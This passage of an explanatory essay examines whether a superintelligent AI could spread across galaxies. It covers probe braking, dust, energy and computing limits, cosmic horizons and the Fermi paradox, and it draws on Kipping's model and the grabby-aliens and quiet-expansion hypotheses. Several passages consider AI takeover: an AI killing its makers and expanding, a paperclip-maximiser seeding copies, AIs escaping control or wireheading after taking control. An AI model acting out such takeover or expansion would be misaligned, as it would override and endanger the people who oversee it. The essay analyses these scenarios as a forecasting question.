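| Braking method | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within range | Time to power all launches, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
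| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last method relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probe and works only for very distant galaxies. The title comes from the fusion case.

These times cover only the launches. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach Andromeda, and billions of years to reach the most distant galaxies on the list.

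Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the most vulnerable part of the design. Their fission rocket expels exhaust at about 4% of the speed of light and needs a starting mass of 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light. If the exhaust were half as fast, the rocket would need a starting mass of about 32 million tonnes. A probe that could brake against a galaxy's magnetic field would avoid this problem, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out to keep the design conservative.

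The estimate is just as sensitive to the assumed amount of dust. They assume a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, which is what a speck of about 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers at 99% of the speed of light. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to launch for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and they allow for 40. But the number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies, so the probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

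The direct flights weaken the argument about selection, because selection needs many generations. In this design, probes reach every galaxy in one hop and spread to nearly all its stars in one or two more. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that this would also make it easier for whoever launched the probes to keep them to a common plan. A machine that wanted to expand without creating rivals would have good reason to choose direct flights.

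### What nobody has built

The calculation shows that known physics allows such a project, but not that anyone can build the parts. The most important part, a machine that copies itself completely from raw rock, doesn't exist.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a probe of under 100 kilograms using current and near-future technology. It would scoop up asteroid material, print metal parts, and assemble them with a robotic arm. They estimate that it could copy about 70% of its own mass:

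| Made from the asteroid | Brought from Earth |
|---|---|
| Frames, brackets and other structures | Computers, chips and sensors |
| Antennas and connectors | Solar cells |
| Mechanical parts of the printer and mining arm | Lasers and optics |
| Mechanical parts of the thrusters | Circuitry, power cables and the electrical parts of motors |

Each copy of the self-replicating probe needs about 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, so a tonne of these parts would be enough for only 43 copies. The design also depends on sunlight, which confines it to the solar system. Borgue and Hein thought AI was too immature to run a large factory in space, so they kept the probe small and partly controlled from Earth. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so electronics are now the harder obstacle.

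People who work on self-copying machines disagree about how close the technology is. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls it a near-term capability. Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue* reports that Ellery's research group has extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) describes a von Neumann probe as "far beyond our capabilities" and points out that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which no Mars rover can. Both assessments are reasonable, because printing a simple metal part is a step towards self-copying but is still very far from making a computer chip out of rock.

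Commercial plans also rely on parts from Earth. In June 2026, Musk wrote that a "legion" of Tesla's Optimus robots combined with solar panels would be the first von Neumann probe, according to Asianet Newsable. But SpaceX's plan, as Fortune (2026) describes it, is to build satellites on the Moon from local aluminium, titanium and silicon while shipping in chips from Earth. A factory like this could grow quickly, but only as long as the shipments continued.

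Nobody has braked a spacecraft from even 1% of the speed of light, or tested one against dust at that speed. A one-milligram grain would hit with about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Nobody has built a machine that works for thousands of years either. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, were still working more than 45 years later, but a flight to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take about 100,000 times as long. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) suggests that probes could survive such journeys by resisting damage, repairing themselves, or travelling in large numbers.

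Machines can also lose precision as they copy themselves. Software can check its own copies for errors, but a worn tool makes a slightly worse tool. If every generation lost 1% of its precision, only 37% would be left after 100 generations. Ellery proposes measuring and recalibrating the equipment in each generation. Individual failures would not stop the spread as long as each probe produced more than one successful copy on average. If each probe sent out ten copies and eight failed, the number of probes would still double every generation.

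No law of nature seems to make any of these problems unsolvable. A superintelligence with millions of years to work on them might well solve them all, and it could test its designs in the solar system first. It is much harder to say whether solving them would take decades or many thousands of years.

### What a machine could do with a star

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 30 trillion times the power that people now use. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization would surround its star to capture all of its power. The orbiting data centres that companies now plan would be a tiny fraction of such a structure. In Tegmark's account, Dyson imagined rearranging Jupiter into a shell of habitats around the Sun. A shell at the distance of Earth's orbit would have about 500 million times Earth's surface area.

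A Dyson sphere collects only the energy its star gives off. The Sun will burn about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, and Tegmark calculates that a perfect sphere would convert only about 0.08% of the Sun's mass into usable energy. If a machine could convert 42% by feeding one Sun-like star to a fast-spinning black hole, it would get as much energy as Dyson spheres would collect from 525 such stars. A machine seeking more energy might therefore do better to improve its power plants than to visit the next few hundred stars, though it would first have to find or make a suitable black hole.

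Seth Lloyd showed that energy limits the speed of any computer, and that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if the computer uses all the energy in its mass. Tegmark calculates that this is 36 orders of magnitude faster than the computer he was writing on. He also gives a lower figure of 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a computer that stores one bit per atom. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom estimates, one kilogram of this slower computer could run 5 × 10²³ minds.

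A machine trying to compute as much as possible, for example to run more minds, would probably run short of energy long before it ran short of matter. Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, and the minimum amount depends on the temperature. At the present temperature of deep space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Sun's whole output could erase about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second. A single kilogram computing at Lloyd's limit would need more than 30 times that output if it erased one bit with each operation, though designs that erase fewer bits would need less.

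Ord describes how a machine could get more computing from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. In 500 billion years, expansion will have lowered the background temperature to about a trillionth of what it is now. If temperature were the only limit, a given amount of energy would then support a trillion times as much computing. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned the idea, and that hardware may never work reliably in such cold. If the idea is right, a machine that can wait should collect matter and energy early but use almost none of it for hundreds of billions of years.

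### Why growth cannot stay exponential

Machines spreading through space could not keep growing by a steady percentage each year indefinitely, though economies and populations often grow this way for a time. At 2% a year, anything that grows for 10,000 years becomes 1.02^10,000, or about 10⁸⁶, times as large.

The observable universe doesn't contain enough matter for a civilization to grow by 2% a year for 10,000 years, even if it began with a single atom. Ord puts the mass and energy of the part that people could ever affect at about 10⁵³ kilograms, which would amount to about 6 × 10⁷⁹ atoms if all of it were hydrogen. The observable universe has about 22 times the volume of that part, so even on this generous count it contains only about 10⁸¹ atoms. After 10,000 years, the civilization would need 100,000 times that number.

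It would run into trouble much earlier, because it could not reach new resources fast enough. Ord estimates that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. If this rose by 2% a year, it would overtake each of the following sources in turn:

| Source of power | Watts | Years until 2% growth uses all of it | Time for light from Earth to reach it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 490 | A fraction of a second |
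| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,570 | Minutes |
| All stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2,850 | Tens of thousands of years |
| All stars in the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3,900 | Many billions of years |

A civilization could sustain this growth until it used all of the Sun's output. Within another 1,280 years it would need the output of the whole galaxy, but its fastest probes would have crossed only a small part of the galaxy by then.

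If probes spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume of the sphere they have covered grows with the cube of time. After *t* years, it is growing by about 3/*t* a year, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after 1,000 years, and 0.0003% after a million years. Steady growth of 2% a year is faster than this after 150 years. Growth of 1% a year is faster after 300 years, when the sphere's radius can be at most 300 light-years, the distance light has travelled. Ellery reports the same radius for the "light cage", a model in which an exponentially growing civilization uses up its resources faster than it can reach new ones.

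The cube law is an upper limit. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside the sphere grows only with the square of time.

Better technology postpones the limit but doesn't remove it. Switching from Dyson spheres to black holes would multiply the energy from each star by 525, enough for a little over 300 years of growth at 2% a year. Even the 36 orders of magnitude between Tegmark's computer and Lloyd's limit would allow only about 4,200 years of growth at that rate.

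Expansion can continue after exponential growth has ended. Ellery objects that models like the light cage describe colonists driven outwards by overpopulation, and that a probe built for exploration needs only enough material at each star to make its copies. A machine whose goal was to acquire as many stars as possible would also keep going, because a million new stars would count the same towards that goal whether they added 10% to its territory or a billionth. But a machine whose goal was to grow by a fixed percentage every year, as a company's might be, would inevitably fail within a few thousand years.

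### Galaxies that are already out of reach

Machines could not spread faster than light, and the expansion of the universe limits how far they could ever get. Gravity holds together our Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies, but the space between groups is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. According to the standard model of cosmology, distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. A galaxy 17.3 billion light-years away will then recede as fast as light, so nothing sent towards it will ever get closer.

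Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see the rest only because the light set out long ago. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, have already crossed this boundary.

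A probe that keeps up a constant 10% of the speed of light can cover a tenth of the distance light can and reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. A probe that coasts doesn't get as far as one that keeps up its launch speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows it down. Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes, launched at half the speed of light, get about four billion light-years from Earth. If they stopped to accelerate again along the way, they could get about twice as far.

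The boundary is also closing in. Every year about three more galaxies pass permanently out of reach, and many writers give this as a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional machine sets out at once partly for this reason. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers, "Not really." The loss is large in absolute terms but tiny as a share of what is left:

| Launch delayed by | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
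|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

A machine trying to reach as many galaxies as possible might do better to wait until it can build faster probes. Suppose it could launch probes now at 50% of the speed of light, or develop ones that travel at 51%. The faster probes would reach about 6% more volume, enough to make up for a delay of almost 300 million years. Waiting also wastes starlight, but Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass. A machine that could get energy from black holes would therefore lose very little by letting the stars burn in the meantime.

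The receding galaxies are thus a weak reason for a machine to leave within its first million years. Competition is a stronger reason, since a rival with a head start could claim the nearest galaxies first. A machine might also launch early to guard against its own destruction.

All of these distances assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps the same density forever. Ord warns that this is not settled. If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a machine could reach, although matter might decay before the machine got to most of them. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a machine would have far less time.

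### One mind or government across light-years

Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, so a computer the size of a planet could think as a single mind, though slowly. Light would take more than six minutes to cross a Dyson swarm the size of Mercury's orbit. In that time, each kilogram of Tegmark's less extreme computer would perform about 2 × 10⁴³ operations. A mind of that size would have to either think very slowly as a whole or leave most of its thinking to separate parts.

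Sending a question and getting an answer takes years between stars, and about five million years between the Milky Way and Andromeda. A government could still send out laws and news, but it could not respond to an emergency in time, so the rules it built into its probes would have to cover circumstances nobody had foreseen.

Ord calculates that nothing can travel more than about 8.2 billion light-years from Earth and still return, or even send a message back. That distance is half the radius of the reachable universe, so it encloses only an eighth of the volume. Machines from Earth could therefore never report back from about seven in eight of the galaxies they could reach.

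A singleton could not command such a territory, but it could fill it with copies that shared its goals. This would be enough for an agent that wanted paperclips everywhere, since it would value even the paperclips it never learned about. Ord treats the drift of values between distant settlements as a serious risk that a civilization might work hard to prevent. It would have to do this early, because in about 150 billion years the Local Group and every other group will be cut off from one another, and no correction could pass between them.

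Distant galaxies would be much less useful to a machine whose goal was to gather the results of its computing at home. About two billion galaxies are close enough to send results back, but they would have to do so while the universe was still relatively warm, when computing takes more energy. Ord estimates that a billion of them might contribute no more computation than a single galaxy could do after waiting 500 billion years. Such a machine might settle in a large cluster of galaxies, which gravity would hold together, and have little use for anything beyond it.

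## What the untouched sky shows

If machines from Earth could spread across galaxies, machines from older planets could have done so long ago. Planets have been forming for roughly ten billion years, and Earth is only 4.5 billion years old. Yet nobody has found an alien machine in the solar system, and the stars show no sign of having been put to use. Forecasts about AI rest mostly on theory and on short tests of present systems. The sky offers a different kind of evidence, covering billions of years in which other civilizations could have built machines.

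### The argument of Hart and Tipler

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. The astrophysicist Michael Hart, in 1975, and the physicist Frank Tipler, in 1980, turned this question into an argument that we are alone in the galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) restates the argument and extends it to the whole universe.

A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in ten million years. Even if its descendants spent nine years building for every year they spent flying, the crossing would take only 100 million years, about 1% of the galaxy's age. So if anyone in the galaxy had launched machines that spread without limit more than 100 million years ago, the machines would be here by now, and their absence implies that nobody did.

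Hart and Tipler also concluded that no technologically advanced species had arisen in the galaxy before us. This follows only if nearly every such species would launch machines of this kind, which is a version of the forecast of endless expansion. Someone who doubts that forecast can accept that nobody nearby launched such machines and still believe the galaxy has had many civilizations.

Kipping describes several attempts to avoid even the more modest conclusion. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that the machines might have left our solar system alone because intelligent life was evolving here. That would require a single policy across a galaxy in which a message can take tens of thousands of years to arrive. They also suggested that some civilizations might build probes that hunt other probes, but Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that such predators would not reduce the number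 of probes by much. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement could leave large gaps, because ships have a limited range and some colonies never send any out. We might live in one of those gaps. Kipping thinks gaps are less likely with machines, because they can stop in many more kinds of places than living settlers can.

The machines might also be here unnoticed, since a small, dormant probe on the Moon would be easy to miss. But we would notice a machine that turned all the matter it found into computers, because the asteroids would be gone. The argument is therefore strongest against the kind of machine that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

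### One launch per million galaxies

Hart and Tipler concentrated on the Milky Way, but machines that can cross a galaxy might also cross the space between galaxies. Kipping's model of this spread has only three parameters: how often a galaxy launches machines that spread without limit, how fast they travel, and how soon after the Big Bang the first launch could have happened. Once the machines reach a galaxy, Kipping counts it as filled forever, meaning only that it no longer produces observers like us. The machines need not be visible from a distance.

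The share of galaxies filled by now is

*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the average number of launches whose machines would have reached a given galaxy by now. The same formula describes rain on a tiled floor. If drops fall at random, with an average of *X* drops per tile, a share e^(−*X*) of the tiles stays dry. Kipping calculates *X* by adding launches inside the galaxy to launches elsewhere:

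*X* = λ*T* + λ*n* ∫ *V*(*t*) d*t*

Here λ is the number of launches per galaxy per billion years, *T* is the time since launches became possible, and *n* is the number of galaxies in a given volume of space. *V*(*t*) is the volume from which machines launched at time *t* could have arrived by now. This volume grows with the cube of the machines' speed, so machines ten times as fast need about a thousandth as many launches to fill the same share of the universe.

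For the earliest launch date, Kipping uses the one planet known to have produced a technological species. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to do it. If suitable planets existed almost from the start, the first launches could have come 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. A more cautious estimate begins with Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five rocky planets smaller than the Earth. If no rocky planets are older than these, and nobody evolved faster than we did, the first launches came after 7.3 billion years. Half of all galaxies would be full today at the following rates:

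| Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Speed | Launches needed to fill half the universe | The same, per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 billion years | 10% of light speed | One per 240,000 galaxies | One per 24 quadrillion |
| 4.5 billion years | 10% of light speed | One per million galaxies | One per 100 quadrillion |
| 4.5 billion years | Close to light speed | One per billion galaxies | One per 100 quintillion |

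These rates are so low because each launch covers a huge region. At the density of galaxies that Kipping assumes, machines that set out at the earlier date and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would by now have reached about three million galaxies. Later launches would have reached fewer, but one launch per million galaxies is still enough to fill half of the galaxies.

The universe is half filled when *X* is 0.69. Ten times as many launches would raise *X* to 6.9, filling 99.9% of the universe and leaving little room for us.

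The model counts only launches that succeed completely. Most waves of machines could break down, lose interest or get all they wanted after a few thousand stars, and none of these would count towards the one per million. The figures therefore suggest that almost nobody has launched machines that never stop, but they don't rule out self-copying probes that stopped early.

### Why observers live in untouched regions

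Even this conclusion does not follow from our existence alone. Suppose machines have filled 99.9% of the universe, and no new civilization can arise where they have been. Everyone who wonders about aliens then lives in the remaining 0.1% and finds their planet untouched. They would find the same thing if nobody had ever launched a machine. Similarly, a postal survey asking whether people receive their post would get almost no complaints, because people who don't receive their post wouldn't get the survey.

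The next step is to consider how many observers each possibility would contain, but philosophers disagree about how to do this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the relevant observers who actually exist. Observers like us all live in untouched regions, whether such regions are common or rare, so an untouched Earth reveals very little. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also give more weight to possibilities that contain more observers.

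Kipping works out what the self-indication assumption implies if civilizations and launches always occur in the same proportion. Where launches are very rare, civilizations are rare too. Where launches are frequent, machines fill most galaxies before anyone else can evolve in them. The number of civilizations like ours is then proportional to *X* × e^(−*X*), which is highest when *X* is 1:

| Average number of launches reaching each galaxy (*X*) | Share of galaxies filled | Civilizations like ours, as a share of the maximum |
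|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

On this reasoning, machines have probably filled about half the universe already, and we live in the other half. Kipping offers this as a heuristic and notes that there is no agreed theory of how to reason about one's own existence.

The result also depends heavily on the fixed proportion of civilizations that launch unlimited machines. Suppose the proportion is one in a thousand in one possible universe and one in a billion in another. The second universe can hold a million times as many civilizations before machines begin to crowd them out, so the self-indication assumption strongly favours it. The assumption seemed to show that machines are on their way, but it can also suggest that civilizations are common and their machines rarely spread. Nobody knows the true proportion,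 which is the most important number for a forecast about AI.

### What telescopes could see

Besides knowing that we exist, we can see billions of other galaxies through telescopes. People in an untouched region could see the filled regions if the machines changed how galaxies look and the light had time to arrive.

Suppose that machines set out from a place a billion light-years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from their first projects would take a billion years to reach Earth. Machines travelling at 10% of the speed of light would take ten billion years, so people on Earth would have nine billion years to notice them before they arrived. That warning time would fall to one billion years at half the speed of light, and to only ten million at 99%. An empty sky is therefore good evidence that slow, conspicuous machines have not been spreading nearby for very long, but much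 weaker evidence about fast ones.

The physicist Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, built an earlier and more detailed model. It treats each expansion as a growing bubble, like those in a liquid starting to boil, and includes a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the matter around them. If the probes are fast enough and the delay is long enough, the probes reach observers before the light from the change does, so nobody can see it coming.

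Olson's model works best when expanding civilizations are rare, because each one's bubble then has time to grow very large before it meets another. The model therefore does not assume that most civilizations expand.

A civilization whose machines used most of a galaxy's starlight would still have to release the energy as heat, so the galaxy would be faint in visible light and bright in the infrared. The G-HAT survey looked for this pattern in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. Ivliev reports that it found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilization. This is evidence against machines that surround every star they reach, but hardly any evidence against machines that use very little power or wait before using any.

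If astronomers found an expanding region, it would limit what machines from Earth could ever take. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) models two civilizations that expand at the same speed and each keep whatever they reach first. Suppose people see machines setting out three billion light-years away, at 90% of the speed of light. By the time the light arrives, the machines have covered 90% of the distance. If people launch their own machines that day, the two fronts meet only about 150 million light-years from Earth. If people saw two such civilizations at right angles in the sky, both expanding at more than about 76% of the speed of light, the two would eventually surround the machines from Earth.

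### Grabby aliens

Hanson, the economist who modelled colonists racing to the next star, later worked with three others on a theory in which the empty sky and our early arrival have the same cause. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines "grabby" civilizations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. No civilization like ours can arise inside their territory.

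The theory begins with the puzzle of why we may have appeared so early in the universe's history. If life has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing *n* such steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance. The Sun will last about ten billion years, but the smallest stars may last 20 trillion. If planets around long-lived stars are suitable for life, more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today.

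Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon have taken all the space, so any civilization that finds an empty universe must arrive before then. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. To estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, they treat today as a typical date for one to begin. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. We would probably see some if they expanded slowly, so they must expand at a large fraction of the speed of light.

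On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our civilization would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The 40% to 50% estimate is close to Kipping's 63%, but the agreement is weak support for either, because both calculations treat us as typical of those who arise before machines take over the remaining space. That shared assumption is largely why both find the universe about half occupied.

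The theory also implies that astronomers can expect to find a quiet civilization nearby only if such civilizations almost never turn grabby. If one in every 1,000 did, there would be about 1,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one, scattered over a region containing hundreds of thousands of galaxies or more. For us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way, fewer than about one in 10,000 could turn grabby. For us to expect one to be active there now, the figure would have to be below about one in ten million, even if quiet civilizations typically last a million years.

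### Whether there were any hard steps

The puzzle about our early arrival assumes that the evolution of intelligent life required hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any.

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983 after noticing that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, we should have appeared earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligent life usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we are a rare case in which it evolved before the star died.

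Later writers proposed particular steps, most often the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, about 840 million years apart on average. The hard-steps model predicts both the single occurrences and the even spacing.

Mills and colleagues offer a different explanation for the delay. Animals could not evolve until the Earth's surface had become fit for them, and such geological change takes billions of years regardless of evolutionary luck. Once the conditions were right, the next step might have been quite likely. A step might also look unique for reasons other than improbability. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

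If they are right, the grabby-aliens theory no longer has a puzzle to solve or a rule for dating when civilizations appear. Kipping designed his model to avoid this weakness, and it does not need hard steps. But their alternative makes the empty sky harder to explain. If planets like the Earth tend to produce technological species, there should be more such species, and something later in their history must explain the absence of their machines.

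### Whether AI could explain the silence

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever prevents nearly all lifeless matter from turning into a civilization that spreads across its galaxy. He listed nine steps in that process, eight of which are in our past. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that superintelligence might be the filter, and so still ahead of us. He places the danger before a civilization is securely settled on more than one planet. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) explains that, in that case, advanced AI would limit how long any technological civilization lasts.

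This explains why we see no living aliens, but not why we see no machines built by them. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI makes the puzzle worse, because machines could settle other stars more easily than the creatures that built them. If an AI killed its makers and then expanded as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, it would be at least as conspicuous as its makers would have been. Olson makes the same point about civilizations of "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain". Even if they never chose to expand, one of them might carelessly build a superintelligence that did, and its expansion could be one of the largest things visible in the universe.

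Garrett's proposal works only if AI destroys a civilization and then fails to expand. That could happen if AI weapons ended a war by wrecking the machines' own factories and power supplies, or if an AI wireheaded after taking control. A takeover by a capable machine with an unbounded goal would not explain the silence.

The empty sky has two possible explanations. Perhaps AIs able to expand almost never arise, because life is rare, intelligence is rare or civilizations collapse before they can build them. Or perhaps such AIs do arise but don't expand, or expand in ways that we can't see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, supports the first explanation. It argues that scientists are so uncertain about the origin of life and intelligence that it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe. Suppose a typical galaxy has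 a 50% chance of having 100 civilizations and a 50% chance of having practically none. The average is 50, which makes an empty galaxy seem surprising even though the chance of one is 50%.

The two readings have very different implications for a machine on Earth. If nobody else has ever built an AI, the silence reveals nothing about what an AI would do. If thousands of civilizations have built them, the silence is strong evidence that they stay at home or keep quiet. The following example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose we begin by giving equal chances to the views that AIs in control of a planet generally expand and that they never do. Suppose also that the sky would certainly look different if such AIs were both common and expansive. The chance we should give to expansion after seeing an empty sky depends on how common we thought they were:

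| Chance that AIs in control of planets are common | Chance that they generally expand, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

If someone thinks civilizations are probably rare, the untouched sky should hardly change their confidence in expansion. Even the larger drops in confidence are somewhat overstated, because machines travelling at nearly the speed of light could be common and still give us very little warning.

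### Reasons for machines to stay at home

Defenders of the second reading have to explain why machines would not expand. Ivliev surveys the reasons they have proposed and concludes that most of them are not complete explanations.

In 2012, John Smart published the transcension hypothesis, which proposes that advanced civilizations build ever denser and more efficient computers instead of spreading outward. This would avoid the delays that slow down a mind spread over light-years. Ivliev objects that a civilization can do both. It could spend nearly all its resources at home and still send backups to other stars, so that a single accident wouldn't destroy everything.

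Ivliev puts the case for backups as a simple inequality:

*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance, over a billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the share of its energy that the backups would use. Because a few small probes take little energy, almost any civilization that wants to survive should send some. But *c* doesn't include the danger the backups might pose. If there is a 1% chance that copies at other stars will change their goals and attack, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster at home, sending them makes the civilization less safe. An AI that was sure its copies would not turn on it would still have reason to send them.

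The aestivation hypothesis, which Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017, says that the machines are dormant, waiting for a colder universe in which the same energy supports more computing. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting has no special advantage. A computer has to get rid of the disorder it creates, but it can transfer that disorder to any nearby matter that is still orderly instead of releasing it into space as heat. It can erase one bit for each bit of order it uses up, and this ratio will be the same in the distant future as it is now.

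Even if a civilization would benefit from waiting, that would not explain why the stars look untouched, because it would have good reason to collect and guard resources before going dormant. Its machines would have to do this without leaving any trace that we can see.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that exponential growth has limits. In their sustainability solution, civilizations that expand too quickly exhaust their resources and collapse, while those that last grow slowly or not at all. But even a civilization whose frontier advanced at a thousandth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in 100 million years, about 1% of the galaxy's age. The solution therefore works only if lasting civilizations stop growing altogether. The collapses would also have to be complete, because a few surviving probes could resume the expansion after their makers had gone.

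*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* offers a gentler reason AIs might stop expanding. It argues that AIs subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and that as they become safer and wealthier, cooperation becomes more worthwhile and extra resources bring less benefit. But as with the 32 paperclips, diminishing returns stop an agent from taking more only if taking more has some drawback.

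In an article published in Russian in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that civilizations become too complex for their members to run, so they hand major decisions to rational AI advisers, which turn down projects motivated by prestige or romance. Ivliev traces a similar idea to Rudolf Albrecht, who argued in the 1980s that the technology needed to expand into space might change people's reasons for wanting to go.

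Popov's explanation works for a civilization that has no better reason to expand than prestige or romance. But rational agents can want different things. An adviser serving people who accepted the argument of "Astronomical Waste" would recommend settling as many stars as safety allowed, and an AI that wanted paperclips would not need a romantic motive to expand. Ivliev's argument for backups also still holds, because it doesn't depend on prestige or romance.

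### Expansion too quiet to notice

Ivliev therefore expects quiet expansion. The turning point in this account is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which AI systems can design, run, repair and extend factories and computers away from the home planet without regular help from living beings. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. After that point, sending probes to other stars becomes so cheap and useful that at least some civilizations would do it.

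These probes would be small, spend most of their time dormant, send few signals and copy themselves only within set limits. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years of a typical starting point, and a civilization could send a probe to each. If every successful probe made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. None of our telescopes could see them around another star.

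Ivliev's main explanation for the silence is that no old civilization passed the turning point in the part of the galaxy from which it could have reached us. If any had, some of their probes should have arrived here, however quiet they were. Ivliev offers quiet expansion only as a secondary explanation, for why we might have missed such civilizations if they did exist.

Ivliev suggests looking for signs of quiet expansion on the Moon, on the asteroids and in the regions of stable orbits near the planets, where a dead probe could remain for a very long time. A careful search that found nothing would count against quiet expansion, but failing to find waste heat would not.

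Quiet expansion also differs greatly from the future Bostrom describes. A civilization that leaves a small archive at each star and ignores the rest of the matter must have a goal it can achieve with limited resources. If the galaxy were full of quiet probes, that would be evidence that intelligence spreads without seeking everything it can reach.

### One exception in a billion

Any explanation based on what civilizations want fails if even one civilization is an exception. Kipping cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that all aliens would behave alike. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes the same objection to the idea that civilizations destroy themselves, since self-destruction would do little to resolve the paradox even if it stopped 99% of them.

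Suppose that each galaxy has produced 1,000 civilizations with advanced AI. By Kipping's figures, half the universe would now be full if one in a billion of them had launched machines that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and never stopped. At close to the speed of light, one in a trillion would be enough. Transcension, sustainability and rational advice might each keep most civilizations at home, but it is hard to believe that they would keep all but one in a billion there, including those whose AI had escaped their control.

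The objection is weaker against explanations based on physics. If no machine could survive a journey between stars, or copy itself from raw rock, civilizations would stay at home whatever their goals. Shared goals would also be unnecessary if one early civilization had spread quietly and stopped all the others from expanding. But this guardian would itself be a machine that had expanded across the galaxy, and it would have had to keep the same policy everywhere for millions or billions of years.

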